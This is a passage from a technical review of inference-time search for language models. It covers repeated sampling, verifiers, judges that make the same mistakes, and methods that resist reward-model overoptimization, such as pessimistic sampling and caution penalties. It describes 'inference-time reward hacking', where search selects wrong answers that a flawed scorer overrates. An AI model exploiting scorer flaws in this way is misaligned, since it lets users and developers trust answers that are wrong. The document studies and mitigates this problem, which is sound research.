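**Early certain endings** are also mostly an analogy. When a chess program finds a checkmate partway through its search, it can replace an estimate with an exact value. In a word problem, there is usually no such certainty before the final answer, and a reward model can be wrong even then. The nearest counterpart is the exact final check in VGB's guarantee, which lets the method correct errors in all the earlier scores.

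## Repeated sampling with checkers that can and cannot be wrong

Some tasks have a checker for finished answers, such as Lean for proofs or unit tests for programs. A system with such a checker can sample complete answers until one passes, so it doesn't need to score partial ones. If the checker never passes a wrong answer, the system solves more problems the more answers it samples.

### Coverage keeps rising

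Brown and colleagues measured how much repeated sampling helps. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 resolved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time resolved 43%. On competition programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. Repeated sampling can also be cheap. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue resolved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one GPT-4o attempt per issue resolved 24.0% for $39.

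In most cases, coverage c after k samples roughly followed

log c = a·k^b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. This formula describes only coverage, and on the MATH problems voting and reward models turned little of the extra coverage into right answers.

A verifier could not reliably select the rare right answers if they were lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning. To test this, Brown's group graded the reasoning in 105 GSM8K solutions whose final answers matched the answer key, and found it sound in 96. For problems that the model rarely got right, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15 solutions, and three of the other four were for a problem with a wrong answer key. The pool therefore contained right answers that a good verifier could have recognized.

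The programming results have a different weakness, because the same tests both selected and scored the programs. A wrong program that passed them counted as a success. Tests can also reject correct programs. For 35 of 122 competition problems, the tests failed some solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests gave different results when run again on the same program.

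### Tests that pass wrong programs

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) accepted any program that passed the original tests in HumanEval or MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python functions. They then judged the accepted programs with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions that add many more tests. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. The original tests used only whole numbers, so they missed the error.

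Drawing more samples doesn't make the tests stricter. If 80% of a weak model's passing programs are right, unlimited attempts cannot take it above 80%, and a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt is still more accurate. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o for this reason. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed.

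*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) appears to show the opposite. On HumanEval, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because this one is the share of wrong programs that pass, while the earlier one is the share of passing programs that are wrong. If the weak model is right 10% of the time, then out of 100 of its programs, about 10 right ones and 1.4 wrong ones pass, so 12% of the passing programs are wrong. If the strong model is right 90% of the time, 90 right ones and 3.1 wrong ones pass, so only 3% of the passing programs are wrong, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs to begin with.

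A hidden bug can do more harm than a working program does good, so Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed the checker, and counted 0 if nothing passed. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to try at all. When it was low, the Code Llama models benefited from many more attempts than Llama 3.1 70B did. The researchers could not explain this difference.

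### Why later answers are worse

Although each attempt is independent of the previous ones, answers from later attempts are less reliable because easy problems are solved early and hard ones remain.

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of solving half of its problems on each attempt and a 1% chance of solving the other half. A test passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the system retries until an answer passes or it reaches its limit on attempts. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores -1.

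| Maximum attempts | Right answer given | Wrong answer given | No answer | Share of given answers that are right | Net gain per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 3.7% | 70.8% | 87% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 47.0% | 11.3% | 41.7% | 81% | 0.36 |
| 5 | 48.7% | 13.3% | 38.0% | 79% | 0.35 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 71% | 0.30 |
| 50 | 55.6% | 42.0% | 2.3% | 57% | 0.14 |
| Unlimited | 56.0% | 44.0% | 0% | 56% | 0.12 |

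The net gain peaks at four attempts. After four attempts, 94% of the problems still unanswered are hard, and an answer that passes the checker on the fifth attempt is right only 45% of the time. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 4 instead of 1, the net gain would peak at two attempts, and allowing up to five would be worse than never answering.

Stroebl and colleagues built a similar model from measurements of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. Llama has an 87% success rate on 58% of the tasks and a 13% success rate on the rest. A quarter of its wrong programs pass the tests. With these figures, the best limit is two attempts if the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a right one, one attempt if the penalty is twice the reward, and none if it is ten times the reward.

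In the invented example, the share of problems with a right answer never falls. Iyengar gives the formula for a single problem. If each attempt is right with probability p and passes the test with probability s, and the test passes every right answer, the chance of returning a right answer within N attempts is

(p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

This rises steadily towards p/s, which is 95% for the easy problems in the example and 17% for the hard ones. Best-of-N can replace a right answer with a later wrong one that scores higher. A system that stops at the first answer to pass the checker never does this, so allowing it more attempts does harm only if a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

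### Votes and judges that make the same mistake

When no tests exist, a system can return the answer that occurs most often among its samples. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show that this voting method stops improving because the vote settles on the model's most common answer as the number of samples grows. Its accuracy over a benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems on which that answer is right, which they call the modal ceiling.

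On other problems, voting lowers accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote is then right 25% of the time with 11 samples and only 2% of the time with 101. Coverage is already above 99% with 11 samples.

Bay and Yearick examined 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. At least one answer was correct on 88% of the problems. Voting accuracy leveled off at 45% after about 64 samples, compared with about 27% for a single sample. Adding samples does make voting less accurate on some individual problems, but accuracy over the whole benchmark did not fall.

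Their second limit, the correlation ceiling, concerns the measurement of a model's accuracy and not the choice of an answer. Repeated attempts at one problem tend to succeed or fail together because some problems are harder than others. If the correlation between two attempts is ρ, then n attempts carry as much information about a model's average accuracy as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. In the data from Brown's group, ρ was between about 0.4 and 0.6, so 10,000 attempts at each problem were worth about two. Someone who wants a better estimate should test more problems.

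The same formula implies that a panel of judges may add little. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine language models used as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula, the nine are equivalent to about two independent judges.

Iyengar tested whether using more model judges per answer improves answer selection. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers, and a randomly chosen one of eight language models did each check. The system then picked at random among the answers that a majority of checks had accepted. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one check per answer to nine barely changed accuracy. It raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones.

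On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, judges disagreed more about wrong answers than about right ones. Nine checks reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right answers by 7%. With 64 answers per question, accuracy rose by 4.8 points. For a single problem with a very large pool of answers, extra checks help only if they raise the ratio of accepted right answers to accepted wrong answers.

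Unlike the often harmless errors that neighboring positions share in game search, errors that judges share favor particular wrong answers over right ones.

### When the verifier believes the same false premise

In those experiments, the judges happened to make similar mistakes. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) caused a shared mistake on purpose. They added a false statement to programming tasks, for example that the input list is always sorted, but left the required function and the hidden tests unchanged. A language model wrote 64 programs for each task, and a verifier that had read the same false statement wrote its own tests. The system chose the program that passed the most of the verifier's tests.

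The task description affected both the programs and the tests. On HumanEval+, 41% of the list inputs in tests written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model were unsorted when the description was accurate, and 22% when it was misleading. In one task, the chosen program assumed that every number after the first even one was also even. Another program in the pool checked every number, but the verifier had not written a test with an odd number after an even one, which would have distinguished the two programs.

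Across 11 combinations of models and benchmarks, the false statement lowered the accuracy of the chosen programs by 8.4 points on average. Part of this loss came from worse programs, but the share of tasks on which the system had a correct program in the pool and did not choose it also rose by 4.3 points. To isolate the verifier's effect, the researchers kept the same programs and removed the false statement only from the verifier's instructions. That share then fell by 2.9 to 7.9 points, depending on the verifier.

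Increasing the number of tests from the misled verifier from 5 to 30 barely helped. The share of missed opportunities stayed the same on HumanEval+ and fell by 2.6 points on MBPP. The next table compares several remedies on HumanEval+ with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Remedy | Chosen programs that were right |
|---|---|
| None | 77.0% |
| More tests from the same verifier | 78.0% |
| More candidate programs | 76.7% |
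| A separate auditor that does not rely on the premise | 81.8% |
| The auditor with a larger budget | 82.4% |

The auditor restored accuracy to about the 82.1% that the system achieved without the false statement. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so even the largest gain is fewer than ten extra problems solved. The shared mistake reduced the benefit of search but did not eliminate it. In all 11 combinations, the program that the original method selected using the tests affected by the false statement was correct more often than the first sample.

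### Dividing a budget between sampling and checking

A system with a fixed budget has to decide how many answers to write and how much checking to give each one. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, makes this choice from a small trial on problems with known answers. It estimates how often each model solves each problem, how often the checker accepts right and wrong answers, and how strongly the errors overlap. It then picks the plan with the highest predicted success rate.

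Llama-3-8B solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them at least once. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helps only a little, since different models tend to fail on the same problems. Mixing answers from Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B gained 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points it would have gained if their failures were independent.

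Iyengar tested SPLIT on problems outside the trial. In each setting, at least one version came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight. Simple rules each failed somewhere:

- **Always use the strongest model.** This lost about 12 points on MATH with a simulated checker, because small budgets could not pay for even one sample.
- **Check each answer once.** This was nearly ideal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA.
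- **Check each answer nine times.** This lost 3.8 points on GPQA, even though extra checks improved accuracy there. Each check cost as much as a new answer, so nine were too many.
- **Use a fixed acceptance threshold.** This lost 2.6 points on real software issues. With only one attempt, it lowered the share resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected good solutions and the system had no others to try.

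SPLIT needs labeled problems similar to those it will be used on. Its performance also depends on which version is used. On the software issues, a version that treated the checker as equally reliable on every issue lost 2.4 points, almost as much as the fixed threshold did.

The best scoring method also varied by benchmark. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest combined score from several verifiers gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, the same method reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call per answer.

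### Checking can improve as the pool grows

A larger pool gives an imperfect verifier more chances to make a mistake, but it can also make verification easier. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 answers to each question and then check its own work. In each check, the model rewrote an answer as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looked for errors, and judged it right or wrong. Each answer's score was the average of up to 50 checks. If the top answers had similar scores but disagreed, the model compared them in pairs.

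| Benchmark | Questions | Right with one answer | Right with the most common of 200 | Right with self-checking of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 |

Self-checking can find a correct answer that is too rare to win a vote. On one problem from the AIME, a mathematics competition, only one of the 200 answers was right. Self-checking gave that answer 98% and gave the most common answer, which appeared 124 times, 36%. The highest-scoring wrong answer got 76%.

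Zhao and colleagues separated the quality of checking from the growth in coverage by looking only at questions where the pool contained at least one right answer. Accuracy on these questions rose as the pool grew, although they had expected it to fall because the verifier had more wrong answers to reject. Their explanation is that right answers vary in quality. Some skip steps or contain harmless slips, and a larger pool is more likely to include one with clear and complete reasoning, which is easier to verify. In terms of tail competition, enlarging the pool improves the best right answer more than the best wrong one.

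Without the final comparisons, self-checking solved 457 of the MATH problems, slightly fewer than voting. The comparisons help because differences between two answers show the model where to look for an error, and models are better at judging a possible error than at finding one on their own.

These results show that selection by a fallible verifier can keep improving as the pool grows to 200 answers, but they don't cover much larger pools. The main scores come from single runs, and the most striking gain comes from only 15 questions. Checking 200 answers 50 times each takes about 130 million tokens, or $650 per question at the prices of the time. Discarding weak answers early cut this to about $200, and using a cheaper model for the checks reduced it to $12.

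### Search with a proof checker

A sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, so a larger search may find nothing, but it cannot replace a valid proof with an invalid one. In the earlier example with easy and hard problems, a test that passed no wrong answers would raise the net gain to 0.51 with five attempts and 0.82 with 100, and the gain would keep rising towards 1.

This makes very large searches practical. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, the agents used about six billion output tokens. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group whose members helped build the project's platform, reports that the proof took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean code.

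The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The platform, Prove2Me, arranged these in a tree linked by Lean proofs, so many agents could work in parallel. Since Lean checked each link, one agent could build on another's theorem without trusting the other agent's reasoning. If the checker had passed even one wrong step in 1,000, a project this size could have accumulated errors that later steps relied on.

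The agents had an existing proof to guide them, because their plan stayed close to Andrew Wiles's original. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem said the result shows a great deal about what formalization can now do, but nothing about mathematics.

A proof can pass Lean's check without establishing its theorem, because Lean lets an author mark an unfinished part with a placeholder or add an axiom that assumes the result to be proved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the finished proof contains no placeholders and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

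The formal statement must also match what its author meant. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a comparison program confirmed that the statement matched the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A new result may have no trusted statement to compare it with. For example, mathematicians conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone formalizing this mistakenly writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes", the statement becomes easy to prove, and Lean will correctly accept the proof.

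More search can make this kind of mistake more likely. Suppose a system translates a hard conjecture into Lean in many different ways and reports success as soon as it proves one version. The first version it proves will probably be a faulty translation that makes the problem easy. The proof checker is still exact, but the system as a whole can again accept a wrong answer.

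## Ways to search without losing quality

Most tasks have no exact checker, so a search has to use a scorer that sometimes overrates bad answers. Some corrections, such as backtracking and error-minimizing minimax, change the search. Others change only how the program chooses among the candidates.

The table uses invented scores for four answers and shows how often each of four selection rules would return each answer. The percentages are only examples, because every rule except best-of-N has a setting that makes it more or less cautious.

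| Proxy score | Best-of-N | Soft best-of-N | Pessimistic sampling | Best-of-Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 72% | 63% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |

### Choosing less aggressively

Soft best-of-N favors high scores without always taking the highest:

1. Sample N answers and score them.
2. Give each answer a weight of e^(λ × score).
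3. Draw one answer at random in proportion to the weights.

With λ = 0, every answer is equally likely to be chosen. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. The table uses λ = 10, so an answer that scores 0.1 higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduces a variant called best-of-Poisson. It draws the number of samples at random from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always an answer, and returns the highest-scoring sample. If the scores are evenly distributed, its KL distance (how far selection moves from the generator's usual output) is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the average score it reaches. The only setting to tune is μ, but in the researchers' tests, true quality still fell when μ was too high.

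Their tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point directly:

1. Collect a set of answers with both proxy scores and true scores.
2. Replace each proxy score with its rank, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. For a given setting, calculate whether slightly stronger selection would raise or lower average true quality.
4. Adjust the setting until the change is zero.

For soft best-of-N, step 3 has a simple form. Raising λ makes the rule pick higher-ranked answers more often, which helps only if those answers are better than the others it tends to pick. At the turning point, where raising λ stops helping, rank and true quality are therefore uncorrelated among the selected answers.

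The researchers tested this with a 1.4-billion-parameter generator and proxy reward models of 44 million parameters, some trained with 25% of the labels wrong. A larger reward model supplied the true scores for 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. When the true score under best-of-N rose and then fell, the tuned methods stayed at the peak. The best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy's scores, in cases where the proxy was misleading from the start.

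Tuning prevents quality from falling as search increases, but it may not raise the highest quality that search can reach. In the earlier example, where one answer in 100 has a flaw that gives it the highest score, best-of-15 reached a quality of 0.91. Soft best-of-N with rank-based weights reaches at most about 0.89, even with an unlimited pool. *From Curiosity to Caution* also describes the improvement over best-of-N as limited, and suggests that best-of-N already stays fairly close to the generator's usual output unless N is enormous.

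HedgeTune adds negligible computation. The main burden is obtaining the true scores, which the developer needs only once for each generator and scorer. HedgeTune also assumes that the quality curve changes direction at most once. This isn't always true, so plotting the whole curve is safer.

### Limiting how much more likely an answer can become

Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as the generator does, so a large search can turn a rare mistake into a common one. The pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues sets a limit that doesn't depend on N. With scores from 0 to 1 and a caution setting β, it works as follows:

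1. Sample N answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold at which the answers' average excess over the threshold is β, counting lower-scoring answers as zero.
3. Go through the answers in random order. Accept each one with a probability equal to its excess over the threshold, divided by the largest possible excess.
4. Return the first accepted answer.

For the four answers in the table and β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.65. The top two answers exceed it by 0.25 and 0.15, an average of 0.1 over all four. The largest possible excess is 0.35, so the method accepts the top answer 71% of the time and the next one 43% of the time. It never accepts the other two.

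In the ideal version of this rule, no answer can become more than 1 + 1/β times as likely, which is 11 times when β = 0.1. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is bad but gets a perfect score. Best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time, while the pessimistic method returns it at most 0.11% of the time, however many samples it draws. Soft best-of-N also has a limit, but it is much looser. With λ = 10, it can make an answer up to 22,000 times as likely.

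The guarantee compares the method with an ideal selector. Apart from constant factors, its loss of quality is at most

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β,

where ε² is the scorer's mean squared error. If answers are simply right or wrong, C is 1 divided by the generator's chance of being right. The β·C term is the price of caution, and the ε²/β term is the harm from overrated answers. They balance when β = ε/√C. For a generator that is right 25% of the time and a scorer with ε = 0.01, the best β is 0.005, and each of the three terms is 0.02. The method then needs a few hundred samples or more.

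Huang and colleagues call the method "scaling-monotonic" because this limit on the loss still holds as N grows. Despite the name, quality can fall as N grows if it starts out better than the guarantee requires, though never below the guaranteed level. In their experiments, accuracy was almost always steady or rising.

They also repeated their best-of-8,192 tests, which covered four reward models and three benchmarks, with the pessimistic method. The clearest gain came with the smallest reward model on GSM8K, where accuracy was 0.9% above a single sample's instead of 5.6% below it. In the other 11 pairings of reward model and benchmark, the margins of error overlapped. The pessimistic method was ahead in seven of them, by up to 6.7 points, and behind in four, by less than one point. The comparison also favored the pessimistic method, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but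 kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

The extra computation is small because the experiments used the same samples to set the threshold and to choose the answer. Setting β is difficult because the formula depends on ε and C, which developers rarely know, but they can tune β on labeled examples instead.

The limit also applies to rare good answers. If only one answer in 1,000 is right and the scorer correctly gives it the top score, the method with β = 0.1 still returns it at most 1.1% of the time. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes the method as too conservative because it holds back every unusual answer, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. It also notes that the method rarely beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

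### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. The method, called caution, reverses a technique from reinforcement learning that rewards a program for exploring situations it cannot yet predict:

1. The generator answers a set of training questions. Nobody needs to grade the answers.
2. The reward model reads each answer, and the developer records its internal activations at an intermediate layer.
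3. A small second network learns to predict those activations.
4. For each new candidate, the program measures the second network's prediction error. A large error suggests that the answer is unlike the ones it learned from.
5. The program subtracts a multiple of this error from the proxy score and returns the answer with the highest result.

The correction for Atari agents followed similar reasoning, since it lowered the values of actions that the agents had rarely tried.

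In one example from the paper, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a laundry problem first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, a short, correct solution rose from 976th to first.

The researchers trained the second network only on GSM8K questions and tested it on three benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512, the largest N they tested.

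| Benchmark | Selection by | Peak | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| GSM8K | Familiarity alone | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| MATH-500 | Reward model with penalty | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| MATH-500 | Familiarity alone | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward model | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward model with penalty | 18.5 | 11.0 |
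| BIG-Bench Hard | Familiarity alone | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty removed most but not all of the decline on GSM8K, contrary to the paper's statement that accuracy rises steadily with N. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. A penalty can limit the damage from a reward model that is wrong most of the time without making that model useful.

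Part of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer in a particular format, and the researchers note that many responses to easier problems contain the right number but don't follow that format. Familiar answers tend to follow it. The wrong laundry solution had both the wrong number and the wrong format. The results therefore don't show how much the penalty helps to identify sound reasoning.

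The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter generator and, for the main results, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from 2023. Stronger reward models may leave less to correct. The weight of the penalty also matters. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8, where a weight of 1 means that only familiarity counts. A second network that predicted the activations more accurately did slightly worse, apparently because it could also predict those of unusual answers.

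The paper proves that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified setting, where the reward model is exact for some features of an answer and wrong about others. In that setting, quality and score are jointly normal, so best-of-N also keeps improving as N grows. The theorem shows that the penalty can speed up improvement, but it doesn't cover the rise and fall in quality seen in the experiments.

Computing the penalty takes about as much work as scoring the answer, and the program can do both at the same time. The method's main weakness is that it can also penalize a correct solution for being unfamiliar, for example because the solution uses an uncommon approach.

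### Adapting to the spread of high scores

Best-of-Tails, from Hsu and colleagues, chooses how cautious to be separately for each prompt. It is bold when very high scores are rare and cautious when they are common:

1. Sample N answers and scale their scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Take the top K scores, where K is about √N. For each, calculate how many times closer it is to 1 than the next score below the group.
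3. Average the logarithms of these ratios to get κ, the estimate of how heavy the tail is.
4. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median κ over many prompts.
5. Give each answer a weight of [1 + (α − 1) × λ × score]^(1/(α − 1)) and draw one at random in proportion to the weights.

Suppose the top five of 16 scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.60. The first four are 8, 4, 2 and 2 times closer to 1 than the fifth, so κ is about 1.2. A prompt with the median κ gets α = 1.5, the value in the table at the start.

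As α approaches 1, the rule becomes soft best-of-N. At α = 2, the weights increase linearly with the score. Most of the change between the two happens close to α = 1. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1.0 is 148 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.5 under soft best-of-N, but 18 times as likely at α = 1.1, 2.9 times at α = 1.5 and 1.8 times at α = 2.

The rule can therefore resist overoptimization by behaving like a much smaller search. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and λ is large, Best-of-Tails at α = 1.5 gives the same mix of answers as best-of-3, whatever the size of the pool. At α = 1.1, it matches best-of-11. Real scores are rarely spread this evenly, but the calculation shows why a large pool may add little.

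Hsu and colleagues tested the method with three generators, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers. On MATH, with Mistral-7B generating answers and a Gemma reward model, it beat all the other rules. With other models or tasks, it sometimes only matched best-of-N or the cautious rule. They plot these results without giving a table of figures, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

Their version of the cautious rule may also be weaker than the original. In their formula, the weights increase with the score from zero, while Huang and colleagues' method excludes every answer below a threshold. This could explain why the cautious rule stopped improving so early in their tests.

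Estimating κ takes almost no computation, but the estimate is noisy. Its standard error is about 35% with 64 answers and 18% with 1,024, and the researchers warn against relying on the estimate with fewer than 50. The method also requires choosing three settings. Even an accurate κ cannot show whether the top-scoring answers are right.

### Combining scorers or answers

A developer can also average the scores of several reward models. Adding models reduces only the part of the error that the models don't share, as with a panel of model judges. The table shows the expected quality of the best of 100 answers when quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1.

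| Reward models | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 2.51 | 2.05 |

Averaging helps with ordinary noise, but rare overrated answers cause most of the harm in a large search. One defense is to use the lowest of the models' scores, so that a bad answer scores high only if every model overrates it. If three models each independently overrate one answer in 100, all three will overrate only one in a million. But if all three share half of their mistakes, the rate is about one in 200. In the earlier example, halving the rate of flawed answers from one in 100 to one in 200 would move the peak only from 15 samples to about 25.

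Reward models may well share mistakes, because developers often train them on similar data and start from similar language models. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Every extra reward model also costs money to train and run. According to *From Curiosity to Caution*, most organizations train only one for each domain.

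Weighted voting adds up the scores of samples with the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. A single wrong answer with a score of 0.95 would lose to three right ones with scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.8. The method needs no extra scoring, but it works only when different responses can have the same final answer, as in mathematics.

With many samples, weighted voting picks the answer with the largest product of frequency and average score. Suppose the right answer appears 30% of the time with an average score of 0.8, and one wrong answer appears 45% of the time with an average of 0.5. A plain vote returns the wrong answer, but a weighted vote returns the right one because its product is 0.24 and the wrong answer's is 0.225. If the wrong answer's average were 0.6, its product would be 0.27 and it would win. Weighted voting fails when the generator often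 makes a mistake that the scorer also rates highly.

### Setting the search budget

All of these methods have settings that depend on the generator, the scorer and the task. A developer who uses best-of-N can often get most of the benefit by measuring where quality peaks and stopping there:

1. **Label a held-out set.** Collect questions like the ones users will ask, and find a reliable way to grade the answers.
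2. **Build large pools.** Generate more answers per question than the largest N under consideration, then score them all.
3. **Plot both curves.** For each N, simulate best-of-N many times from the pools, and record the average proxy score and the share of correct answers.
4. **Find the peak for each difficulty level.** The share of correct answers in the pool measures how hard a question is.
5. **Confirm the choice.** Measure accuracy again on fresh questions.
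6. **Repeat the test after any change.** A new generator, scorer or input format can move the peak.

The next table uses invented numbers. Each difficulty level contains a third of the questions, and the last four columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| N | Average proxy score | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 82 | 45 | 9 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 91 | 61 | 15 | 55.7 |
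| 16 | 0.75 | 93 | 69 | 21 | 61.0 |
| 64 | 0.84 | 90 | 72 | 26 | 62.7 |
| 256 | 0.90 | 85 | 70 | 30 | 61.7 |

The proxy score rises throughout, even when accuracy falls. Overall accuracy falls by only one point after N = 64, which hides an eight-point fall on easy questions after N = 16. The best single budget for all questions is 64 samples. Using 16 samples for easy questions and 64 for the rest would raise accuracy to 63.7% and reduce the average to 48 samples per question. Using 256 for hard questions would raise accuracy further, to 65.0%, but would increase the average to 112 samples.

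In real use, the program must estimate which questions are easy. It can do this from a few initial samples, for example by checking how often they agree. The estimate will put some questions in the wrong group, so the developer should test the whole procedure, including the estimation step.

Step 5 is necessary because the measured peak is the highest of several noisy results, so it is slightly too high on average.

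The smaller the fall in accuracy a developer wants to detect, the more labeled questions they need. To detect a fall of three percentage points, such as the one on easy questions between N = 16 and N = 64, the developer should test both values of N on the same questions and count how many answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The table gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level.

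| Questions whose result changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1% | 430 |
| 10% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 870 |
| 20% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 1,740 |

These numbers apply to each difficulty level separately, so three levels with 10% of results changing would need about 2,600 questions in total. Testing each value of N on a different set of questions would require far more questions, about 4,200 per set to tell 60% accuracy from 57%. A 500-question benchmark such as MATH-500 can reliably detect a fall of about four points if 10% of results change.

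Large pools reduce the number of questions needed, because averaging many simulated searches removes some of the luck from each question's result. If the effect of the larger N on the chance of success has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions, about 350 questions are enough. With human graders, however, grading only the answer selected at each N may cost less than grading every answer in the pool.

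A developer with no labels can use the stopping rule that Yano and colleagues derived from tail competition, although it recovered only part of the lost accuracy in their tests. A low average error on ordinary answers can't replace labels, because the lower bound of Huang and colleagues shows that a reward model with such an error can still make rare mistakes that a large search finds.
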